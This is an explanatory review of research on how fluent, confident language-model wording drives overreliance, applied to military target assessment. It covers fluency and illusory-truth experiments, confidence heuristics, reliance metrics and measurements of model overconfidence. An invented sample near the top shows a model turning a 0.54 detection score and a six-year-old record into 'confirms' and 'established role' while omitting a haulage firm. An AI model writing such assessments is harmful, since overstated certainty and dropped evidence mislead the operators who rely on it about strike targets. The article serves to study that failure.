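# How fluent and confident wording leads people to rely too much on language models, and what it means for military operators

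## What overreliance is and how wording could cause it

Overreliance on a language model means accepting its output when that output is wrong. Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text and then write answers, summaries and plans in ordinary prose. They make mistakes, and a sentence with a mistake in it usually reads as well as the sentences around it. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction have therefore asked whether wording, apart from content, leads people to accept wrong answers. The question matters to armed forces because some staffs have begun trying these models for target assessments and plans. Software used in this way is a decision-support system, which gives a human decision-maker assessments, rankings or recommendations to accept or reject.

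### A fictional example

The following case is invented. An intelligence cell holds three records about a walled compound outside a town. One is a detection from an overhead sensor, whose software has marked several shapes in the yard as military trucks with a score of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another is a database entry that lists the compound as an army storage site, which nobody has updated for six years. The last is a report from an informant who saw lorries leaving at night and could not say whose they were. A haulage firm has premises on the same road. A language model receives all of this and returns the following:

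> The compound is an active military depot. Overhead imagery confirms military trucks at the site, consistent with its established role in army storage. Human sources describe night-time departures, a pattern typical of resupply.

The paragraph replaces the score of 0.54 with "confirms". It turns the old database entry into an "established role" with no date, and it leaves out the haulage firm. An operator checking the paragraph for fabricated facts would find little, since most of its phrases trace back to a record, with the main exception of the word "active".

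*Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence analysts, forbids writing like the depot paragraph. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the "age and continued currency of information", explain the uncertainty behind their main judgments, and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, none of which the paragraph does. The rules also require a clear main message and unambiguous language, so they allow smooth prose. An analyst could follow them and write something just as readable: "There is a roughly even chance that the army uses the compound. The only imagery detection scored 0.54, the database entry is six years old, and the lorries may belong to the haulage firm."

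### Ease of reading, expressed certainty and supporting argument

The model's version gives a reader several separate grounds for believing it, which people often run together under a word like "polish".

Ease of reading is one way wording could cause overreliance. A person can read an answer made of a few short, grammatical sentences in about ten seconds. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to read, understand or recall something. People use the fluency heuristic when they treat that ease as a sign that a statement is true, familiar or important.

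Expressed certainty is a different property. The words "is" and "confirms" leave no room for doubt, and the paragraph contains no hedges, which are phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". People use the confidence heuristic when they take a speaker's certainty as a sign of knowledge.

The depot paragraph also supports its answer with details about the trucks, the storage history and the departures at night. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call such supporting details an explanation, by which they mean reasons why the answer is correct, which need not show how the model arrived at it. The depot paragraph would read the same if the model had repeated the database entry and found the supporting details afterwards.

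A writer can change any of these cues without changing the others. "The compound is a depot" is easy to read and certain, but gives no argument. "The compound may be a depot, because the sensor marked trucks there" includes both a hedge and an argument. Experimenters test the cues separately. Psychologists who study ease of reading can change the contrast of the print without changing the words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment that varies only tone, swapping words like "might" for words like "definitely" and checking that the length stays the same. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants see only a phrase of certainty or doubt and choose whether to use the model's response or look the matter up later. Kim and colleagues showed answers with and without an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People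 Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) combined three levels of certainty with three lengths of explanation to compare nine versions.

Supporting argument also needs separating from evidence that a reader can inspect. "Human reporting describes" points toward a source without producing it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for both things in 368,644 exchanges between users and chatbots, all of them cases where the user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Language that invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority appeared in 31.9 percent of the chatbots' responses, and a written-out web address in 1.33 percent. (Some interfaces keep their sources outside the text, so the second figure probably understates what users could open.)

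Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models write confidently and fluently by default and cannot reliably express uncertainty, so users come to mistake polished style for reliability. Kim and colleagues suggest that many readers judge an explanation by its fluency, or by superficial signs of expertise, without ever engaging with its substance. If so, the argument in the depot paragraph could persuade an operator who has not followed it.

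The depot paragraph could also mislead simply by leaving out information the operator would need to question it. An operator who sees a score of 0.54 can discount it, but not if the paragraph replaces the score with "confirms". Experiments that vary the tone while keeping the content fixed measure the effect of tone, so they would miss this loss of information. They may therefore understate the problem for models that condense raw records.

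### Reliance as behaviour

In this literature, reliance means acting on or agreeing with a system's output. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is likewise a behavior rather than a feeling. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the usual definitions. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

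Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a user acts on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, where a user fails to act because the system raised no alert. An operator who approves a strike on the haulage yard because of the paragraph makes an error of commission. The paper also cites an earlier review in which people made more such errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, so a good record can make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

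Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. They treat algorithm aversion and automation bias as distinct, because a person without automation bias may use the system well instead of rejecting its correct advice.

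Overreliance can also occur without automation bias. An operator may check an assessment carefully, miss the flaw and accept it. This is overreliance because the output was wrong, but it is not automation bias because the operator did not skip the checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing research counts outcomes, which cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

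Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, so a person can have one without the other. Many studies still ask people how far they trust a system, which is simpler than measuring whether they rely on it. An operator who is short of time may accept an assessment they distrust; Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about its source. *Whether to trust* (2024) notes that a person may also trust a system and not act on its advice, because they lack the power to act or fear how others will judge them. A survey of experiments, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found a mismatch between reported trust and behaviour in multiple studies, and it warns that researchers often write their own questionnaires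 without testing their validity.

Even an honest and valid trust score would not show whether an operator relies on the system appropriately. The score rates the system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on telling good outputs from bad ones. An operator who rates their trust at six out of seven might be rejecting the bad assessments or might be accepting all assessments, good and bad.

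Behavioural measures get closer, though the choice among them matters. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. Neither takes account of who was right. Two further measures do:

- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system right, and counts how often the person switched.
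- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person was right at first and the system wrong, and counts how often the person held firm.

Another measure of reliance on numerical estimates is the weight of advice, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes as the degree to which people move their first estimate toward the advice. If an operator first guesses 20 vehicles, reads a model's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 0.75.

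All of these measures except the agreement fraction require a judgment that the person made before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected one. An operator who opens a finished paragraph about a compound has often not formed a view yet, in which case researchers can only count how many right and wrong assessments the operator accepts. A known weakness of this count is that it treats a mistake as overreliance even if the operator would have made the same mistake without the model.

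Calibration is the match between stated or felt confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. They score it as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person can have either without the other. For example, if a model is right 80 times in 100 and an operator states 80 percent confidence in every assessment, the operator is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 20 are wrong.

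### A worked calculation

In a hypothetical example, an operator receives 100 assessments, of which 80 are right. In one scenario, the assessments are bare labels ("depot" or "not a depot"). In the other, the same operator sees the same assessments written as prose.

| | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare labels | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 68 |
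| Prose | 76 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 78 |

With prose, the operator accepts more of the system's output, both good and bad. Total acceptances rise from 72 to 94, and a commander who looked only at that total would conclude that the staff had come to trust the system. But the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad output falls from 15 percentage points to 5, which shows that the operator is relying on the system more while doing worse at telling good output from bad.

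How much it has shrunk depends on the measure. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed treating oversight as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how observers pick out a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to advice-taking. It separates a person's ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, written d′, from their general leaning toward acceptance or rejection, written c. To calculate d′, the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice are each converted to a position on a standard normal curve, and the second is subtracted from the first. Bare labels give 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42, and prose gives 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The leaning, c, is minus the average of the same two positions, so negative values mean readiness to accept. It goes from −0.46 with bare labels to −1.46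 with prose. On this reading, the prose has only slightly reduced the operator's ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, and has mainly made them readier to accept advice of either kind.

Real people also seem only modestly able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Across ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI system adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was correct and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when the system was wrong. Those figures give a d′ of about 0.43, close to the invented operator's. But unlike the invented operator, these people leaned toward rejecting the advice. The systems in those datasets gave their advice as a choice or a probability, without paragraphs of prose. If prose makes people more likely to accept advice, it might sometimes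 correct excessive caution.

In the table, correct decisions rise from 68 to 78, because the operator accepts 6 more wrong assessments but rejects 16 fewer right ones. If both errors are equally harmful, the prose has helped, although approving every assessment would have produced 80 correct decisions, so the operator is adding nothing. If accepting a wrong assessment is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 140 units to 184. The prose makes the overall result worse whenever accepting a wrong assessment is more than about 2.7 times (16/6) as harmful as rejecting a right one.

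*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a standard of acceptance "too lenient for the stakes" and gives the general rule for setting that standard. If correct decisions earn no extra credit, the operator multiplies the odds that an assessment is right by the harm from a wrong rejection divided by the harm from a wrong acceptance. If 80 in 100 assessments are right and both errors are equally harmful, the result is 4, so the operator should reject an assessment only when the signs in front of them are at least four times as probable for a wrong assessment as for a right one. If a wrong acceptance does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the result drops to 0.4, and the operator should reject even some assessments that look slightly more like right ones than wrong ones.

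## Psychology experiments on easily read statements and confident speakers

To apply that rule, an operator needs signs that appear more often with correct assessments than with wrong ones. People may treat ease of reading or a confident tone as such a sign, whether or not it is one. Psychologists studied both cues long before language models existed, mostly using trivia statements and human advisers.

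### The fluency heuristic as an inference from memory

The term fluency heuristic comes from memory research and originally had little to do with truth. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, cite a 1981 study by Jacoby and Dallas in which people identified words behind a visual mask more easily if they had read them earlier on a list. Jacoby and others then proposed that people take the ease of reading a word or name as a sign that they have seen it before. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues had people read a list of non-famous names. A day later, the same people were more likely to judge those names famous, because the names still felt familiar but the readers had forgotten why.

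The effect of easy reading also depends on what people expect. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams that used real words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. People processed the real words fastest, but they most often "remembered" non-words like HENSION by mistake. The experimenters concluded that ease influences people's judgments when it is surprising. If this holds for longer texts, an operator who reads smooth machine-written paragraphs every day may come to expect the smoothness and infer less from it.

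Schooler and Hertwig (2005), in *How Forgetting Aids Heuristic Inference*, turned the idea into a rule for choosing between two objects. If a person recognises both but one of them faster, they infer that this one ranks higher on the quality being judged. For example, when people are asked which of two foreign cities is larger, they pick the name they recognised sooner. In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) tested the rule in four experiments. Retrieval speed correlated with real-world quantities, people could tell which of two names they had retrieved faster, and their choices tended to agree with the rule, especially when they chose quickly. The rule can work for cities because newspapers write more about large ones, so readers see those names more often.

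The memory rule is for comparing two names, and how quickly a person recognises each one depends on how often they have met it in the world. The claim about polished text, that easily processed statements seem truer, is about whole sentences, which a writer or printer can make easier to process whether or not they are true. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list several sources of ease, including the contrast between text and background, handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

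### Colour contrast and repetition

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) is the best-known test of whether statements seem true because they are easy to read. The experimenters showed 229 students 32 statements on a computer screen, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and asked whether each was true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly against the white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as expected from guessing, and the easier ones significantly more often. The experimenters had not shown them the statements beforehand, so the result suggested that ease of reading could raise belief without repetition.

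Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency*, put the effect at d = 0.13, which is small. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. As a rough guide, d = 0.13 means that a randomly chosen easy statement would score higher than a randomly chosen hard one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

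Repetition has a larger effect than colour. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, which Reber and Unkelbach recount, participants heard forty statements and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Later they heard twenty of them again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated ones as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or illusory truth effect. Silva and colleagues quote an effect size of d = 0.49 from a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and others, nearly four times the figure for colour.

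The current estimate is lower than the 2010 figure of 0.49. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report large effects, a pattern that can arise when null results stay unpublished. After correcting for this, they found a Hedges' g (Cohen's d adjusted for small samples) of 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. On the same rough conversion as before, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60 percent of the time. Instead of the single 0.49 from the 2010 analysis, they cite 0.39 for ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and 0.53 for repeated statements compared with new ones.

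The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements. It was no smaller for paraphrases than for word-for-word repeats, although only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases. So if a model repeated the six-year-old entry about the depot in each morning's summary, in slightly different words, readers could come to think the storage claim was better established even though nobody had added any evidence.

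The illusory truth effect is much smaller when people have to judge whether each statement is true on first seeing it. The effect size was then 0.10, not clearly different from zero, compared with 0.47 after passive reading. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy. Ye and colleagues caution that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false did not reliably change the effect, but specific signals that a statement was false often did. These signals included qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that", though the evidence on qualifiers rests on seven effect sizes.

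Repetition makes text easier to process, but it also has other effects, so these results are not all evidence about readability. People may remember hearing a claim and take that as support for it. Ye and colleagues also describe a rival to the fluency explanation, the referential theory, which holds that people judge a statement's truth by how coherently its ideas are linked in memory. On this theory, repetition strengthens those links, and the feeling of ease may be only a by-product. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which models people's answers together with their response times, found that people read repeated items faster, generally leaned toward the answer "true", and showed signs of gathering support for that answer more quickly.

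### Failures to repeat the colour-contrast effect

Colour contrast is the cleaner test of readability because it changes neither the words nor the reader's familiarity with them, but its results vary widely. Silva and colleagues list a study by Parks and Toth in which ease of reading had no significant effect of its own, one by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke with an effect of 0.51, and an experiment by Unkelbach with effects between 1.09 and 1.65. Either the effect depends on details of the set-up that nobody has identified, or some of the estimates are very inaccurate.

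Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, re-examined a finding by Hansen and colleagues that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read, for instance when a high-contrast statement follows several harder-to-read ones. They ran two online studies, one preregistered, in which they varied how many statements in a row appeared in high or low contrast. One condition also included a phase for calibrating the colours. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the contrast nor sudden switches in it changed their truth judgments. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

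The reading times show that the colours did make the text easier to read, yet people believed it no more than before. This makes the result hard to dismiss. If reading speed had not changed, a defender of the fluency explanation could have blamed the screens for the lack of an effect on belief.

Smooth prose might still mislead readers more than text colour does. Readers can see that pale text is hard to read because of its colour, so they may discount the difficulty. A reviewer of the 2026 meta-analysis makes the general point in the published *Peer Review File* that ease loses its value as information when people attribute it to an incidental cause. Smooth prose has no such visible cause, so readers might be slower to discount its ease. This is a conjecture about prose, and it does not strengthen the evidence from the colour experiments.

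The same reviewer warned that the gap between the repetition and colour figures does not show that one type of fluency matters more than another, because nobody had matched the colours and repetitions for how easy they feel to process. In *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues note research in which ease of processing meaning affected truth judgments more than ease of seeing the text did. Well-organised prose probably helps mainly with meaning, so it could have a larger effect than colour.

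### Judging under time pressure

If people believe easy statements because they are not thinking hard, hurrying them should strengthen the truth effect. Three experiments with a total of 317 people tested this using repeated statements. Participants first went through a set of statements without judging whether they were true, and later judged those statements mixed with new ones. Some had to answer within 650 milliseconds in the first experiment and within one second in the second. In the third, the deadlines were based on each person's own speed and averaged 783 milliseconds. Everyone else could take as long as they liked.

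Repetition raised the share of statements that people judged true in all three experiments: from 51 to 61 percent, from 52 to 57 percent, and from 48 to 59 percent. Time pressure did not increase this effect in any experiment. Across all three, the effect was slightly smaller with time pressure (0.45) than without it (0.54), but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the two experiments that included familiar facts, hurried people did not get worse at telling true statements from false ones. Ye and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that the time available for the final judgment matters.

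This counts against the simple view that people form beliefs quickly when they rely on ease and slowly when they rely on knowledge. It better fits the referential theory, which holds that people use their knowledge and respond to repetition in a single quick process.

Time pressure could still increase an operator's overreliance by cutting out checks, even if it does not change the truth effect. The participants judged isolated statements and had nothing to look up. An operator assessing the compound could open the imagery, check the date of the database entry or ask a colleague about the haulage firm, but would not have time to do so under a tight deadline.

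### Ease as a learned cue

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because, in their experience, true statements have tended to be easier to process. If so, they should also be able to learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

In an experiment by Unkelbach, described by Silva and colleagues, participants first judged whether obvious statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", were true or false, and received feedback. In the reversal condition, every true statement appeared in low contrast and every false one in high contrast. When these participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, they called the low-contrast ones true more often than the high-contrast ones. In another experiment, the same reversal training also changed how people responded to repetition, and they judged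 new statements true more often than repeated ones.

Silva and colleagues found the reversal for colour but not for repetition. In their first experiment, some participants trained on material in which every false statement was a repeated one, yet they still judged 62 percent of repeated statements true afterwards, against 54 percent of new ones. In the second experiment, participants learned that high contrast meant false, then judged statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. The training worked for contrast, as they called 69 percent of the low-contrast statements true and 62 percent of the high-contrast ones. But they also called 74 percent of the repeated statements true, compared with 57 percent of the new ones. Silva and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of experience links truth more strongly to repetition than to visual clarity, and that a short training session may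 not be enough to undo this.

Direct instruction can reverse the repetition effect. In *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) told some participants that every statement they had seen earlier was false. These participants judged true about 17 percent of the repeated neutral statements and 58 percent of the new ones. Participants who were not told this judged true 74 percent of the repeated statements and 39 percent of the new ones. However, people had seen the earlier statements only about fifteen minutes before, so many could recall them and apply the instruction. The result shows that people can overrule repetition when they know what it means, but it is weaker evidence on whether repeated statements stop feeling true.

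Both methods depend on information that operators often lack. Unkelbach's participants found out whether their answers were right as they went along. An operator may wait months to learn whether a compound was a depot, or may never find out. Someone who has spent decades reading human-written text would then have little chance to correct the habits they bring to a language model.

### When ease is informative

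Whether those habits mislead depends on how often true and false statements are easy to read. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a statement is true, given that it is fluent:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that 80 percent of true statements are fluent but only 40 percent of false ones are. A fluent statement then has a 67 percent chance of being true, or 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40), while a statement that is not fluent has a 25 percent chance, or 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60). Under these conditions, it is sensible for readers to lean toward fluent statements.

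Now suppose that a text generator makes 95 percent of its true statements and 95 percent of its false ones fluent. The chance that a fluent statement is true is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95), or 50 percent, the same as before considering fluency. A reader who still uses the earlier figures will estimate it at 67 percent.

The same gap appears when most of the output is right. With 80 right assessments in 100, as in the earlier worked example, the old figures would justify raising confidence from 80 to 89 percent on seeing fluent text. With the generator, confidence should stay at 80 percent. This problem can arise even if the generator makes no more errors than a human writer, because it writes its errors as fluently as everything else.

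Reber and Unkelbach argue that using ease as a cue is justified under ordinary conditions, but their argument relies on a different connection, between having met a statement before and its being true. They assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. The chance that a statement made fluent this way is true then equals the share of true statements among all those the person has met, which they think is above half. In one of their examples, 90 percent of the repeated statements are true, and people judge 60 percent of them true regardless of whether they are. People are then right 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). That is better than guessing, but believing every repeated statement would make them right 90 percent of the time.

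Language models also weaken the link between how easy a statement is to read and whether it is true. Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease is a useful sign of truth because it indicates that the reader has met the claim before, and most claims people meet are true. Ease that comes from a model's wording does not indicate this, since a model can write as smoothly about a compound nobody has described before as about a famous airfield.

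It is also unclear how closely ease tracks truth, even in ordinary text. In five experiments with a total of 712 people, participants found information they knew to be true easier to read or hear than information they knew to be false. One of the experiments also included statements whose truth participants did not know, and the difference disappeared for those statements. Ease seems to follow what a reader already believes, which would make it least useful when an operator needs help.

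*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing repeated statements improves accuracy when their source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. Presumably this holds only if the source doesn't keep repeating the same mistake. A system that summarises the same outdated database entry every day repeats the same error each time, so a reader should be no more confident in the claim after the tenth summary than after the first.

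### Confident speakers

As with ease of reading, a confident tone is informative if speakers sound confident more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) used game theory in *The Confidence Heuristic* to argue that deferring to the more confident person can be an efficient way for two people with shared interests to combine what they know. Deferring stops being efficient if one of them sounds equally sure of everything.

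In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked participants to compare two hypothetical financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The advisers were equally good at predicting whether a stock would rise, but one gave more extreme probabilities than the stocks' performance justified. Participants tended to prefer this overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

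That preference can do harm even when both advisers are right equally often. Two analysts might each be right about depots 70 percent of the time, but one reports 70 percent confidence and the other reports 95 percent. A commander who requires 90 percent confidence to approve a strike would hold back after hearing the first analyst and approve it after hearing the second, even though both had the same evidence.

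Confidence can also hurt a speaker's credibility. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments in which people judged the credibility of witnesses. Confident witnesses generally seem more credible than hesitant ones, but an error did more damage if the witness had been sure of the mistaken claim. After an error, a witness who had admitted some doubt could seem more credible than one who had not. Tenney and colleagues took this to mean that people also consider whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

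*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) found that the way people express overconfidence affects how others judge them once their mistakes are known. Participants judged overconfident and cautious people as potential collaborators or advisers, then learned how well these people had actually performed. Overconfident people made a better impression at first. After seeing the results, participants thought less of those who had put their overconfidence into words than of cautious people, but still preferred those who had shown it only through their manner. This preference disappeared when the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that the results could prove false. A written assessment offers its source little protection from being judged for overconfidence, because a sentence like "The compound is an active military depot" leaves no room for excuses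 if it proves wrong.

Confident advisers lose credibility for an error only if someone discovers it. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun compared situations with and without information on an adviser's accuracy. When participants could see the record, they gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong. When that information was unavailable or costly, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the performance data. For operators, this may be the most worrying result in this group of experiments, since it suggests that a confident tone can discourage the checking that would expose errors.

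*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports eleven studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, such as the results of sports games. In most of the studies participants rated the advice, and in the others they chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When asked to choose between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

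Price and Stone made a different comparison, so their result need not conflict with this one. Both of their advisers gave probabilities, and the more extreme ones may have looked like better information about the stocks. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions, and separated advisers' doubt about the event from their doubt about themselves. The alternative version of the depot assessment, which began "There is a roughly even chance that the army uses the compound", states doubt about the compound without any apology from the analyst, so on this evidence it need not reduce the analyst's credibility. However, everybody knows a game is uncertain before it starts, whereas a compound already is or is not a depot, and a commander may treat a probability as a failure to find out.

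### From colour contrast to prose

There is better evidence that confidence makes speakers more credible than that ease of reading makes statements more believable. People favoured confident speakers in several kinds of task. The main exceptions are understandable, since they occur when people learn that the speaker was wrong or when the speaker expresses uncertainty competently. The evidence on ease of reading relies heavily on experiments on text colour, which have conflicting results. There is far more evidence that repetition increases belief, but a polished text may not repeat anything.

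Most studies of speaker confidence had people rate a speaker or choose between two, and did not count how often people accepted a particular wrong claim. This limits what they show about operators, who usually have a single paragraph from one adviser and must decide whether to act on it.

A few experiments have varied wording instead of colour, which makes them more relevant to prose. Reber and Unkelbach describe one by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, in which people found rhyming sayings more convincing than versions without the rhyme, such as "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people more readily believed trivia in concrete language than the same trivia in abstract language. Henderson (2021) examined how robust that finding is. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, a 2019 replication by Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, tested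 more than 450 people, some in person and some online. The effects were 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

Even these experiments used single sentences with roughly the same content in both versions. Besides being easier to read than rough notes, polished prose usually orders the claims, connects them with phrases like "consistent with", and leaves out whatever does not fit. Printing the three records about the compound in darker ink would have made them easier to read, but the operator would still have seen the score of 0.54, the age of the database entry and the haulage firm on the same road.

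## Measurements of how certain language models sound and why training favours it

Researchers can test whether a language model is right more often when it sounds confident. They ask it questions with known answers, then count how often it hedges, how often it asserts, and how often each kind of answer is right.

### Hedging rates and the accuracy of assertive answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families in 2023, using 49 differently worded instructions. When the instructions did not ask for reasoning or a level of certainty, at most 5 percent of answers contained any phrase of certainty or doubt. When the instructions asked for such phrases, the share rose to about 65 percent, and six of the nine models used significantly more phrases of certainty, such as "I'm 100%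 certain", than phrases of doubt.

Answers containing a phrase of certainty were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for answers containing a phrase of doubt and 25 percent for guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but a reader who believed every answer containing a phrase like "I'm certain" would have been wrong 47 percent of the time.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* repeated the count with three newer models, all from 2024, on questions from the same exam collection in five languages. The prompts again called for a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Among strongly worded answers, GPT-4o was wrong 15 percent of the time (11 percent in English), Llama 3.1 70B 39 percent and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B 49 percent.

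GPT-4o also answered about 81 percent of the English questions correctly overall, so its strongly worded answers were only somewhat more accurate than its average. In the two Llama models, accuracy did not differ significantly between strong, moderate and weak wording. The error rate among assertive answers therefore probably fell from 47 percent to 11 more because models answered more questions correctly than because their wording matched their accuracy better. It would rise again on harder questions.

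*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots a snippet of a news article and asked for details such as its headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67 percent of the time, hedged in 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response had been wrong, almost nine in ten wrong answers would have contained no hedge. Tracing a fragment of text to its source is closer to an intelligence cell's work than a multiple-choice exam is. Later studies mostly instruct the model to hedge, so the rate of unprompted hedging in newer models is unclear.

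### The probability inside the model, the number it states and the words it chooses

A model could express its confidence about the compound in three ways, which may disagree. The first is through the probabilities it computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. If the only permitted answers were "depot" and "not a depot", a researcher could read off the probability of "depot", say 0.70. Second, the model might write "90 percent" when asked how sure it is. Third, it might write "confirms" in its paragraph for the operator.

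Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared these three kinds of confidence in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They also asked each question ten times and counted how often the model gave the same answer. To put numbers on the wording, they asked native speakers to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each hedged answer seemed to express. In English, the average range was about 39 to 61 percent, so even a careful reader gets only a rough figure from a hedge.

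The model's internal probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers, confidence expressed in words and, last, stated percentages. The percentages clustered on multiples of five, and some were below 25 percent on four-option questions, where a blind guess would be right 25 percent of the time. Asking the model to put its confidence in words also made the internal probability less reliable. Its average distance from actual accuracy rose from 0.11 when the model only chose a letter to 0.28 when it added a phrase of confidence after seeing a few examples.

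That ranking may not hold for written assessments. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and had some of the models write freely, they used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the internal measure. Its calibration error was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for the confidence the models expressed in words. In free text, a high token probability partly reflects predictable phrasing, and a smooth sentence about the depot can be predictable and still false. Showing operators the model's internal probabilities would therefore not be a simple remedy.

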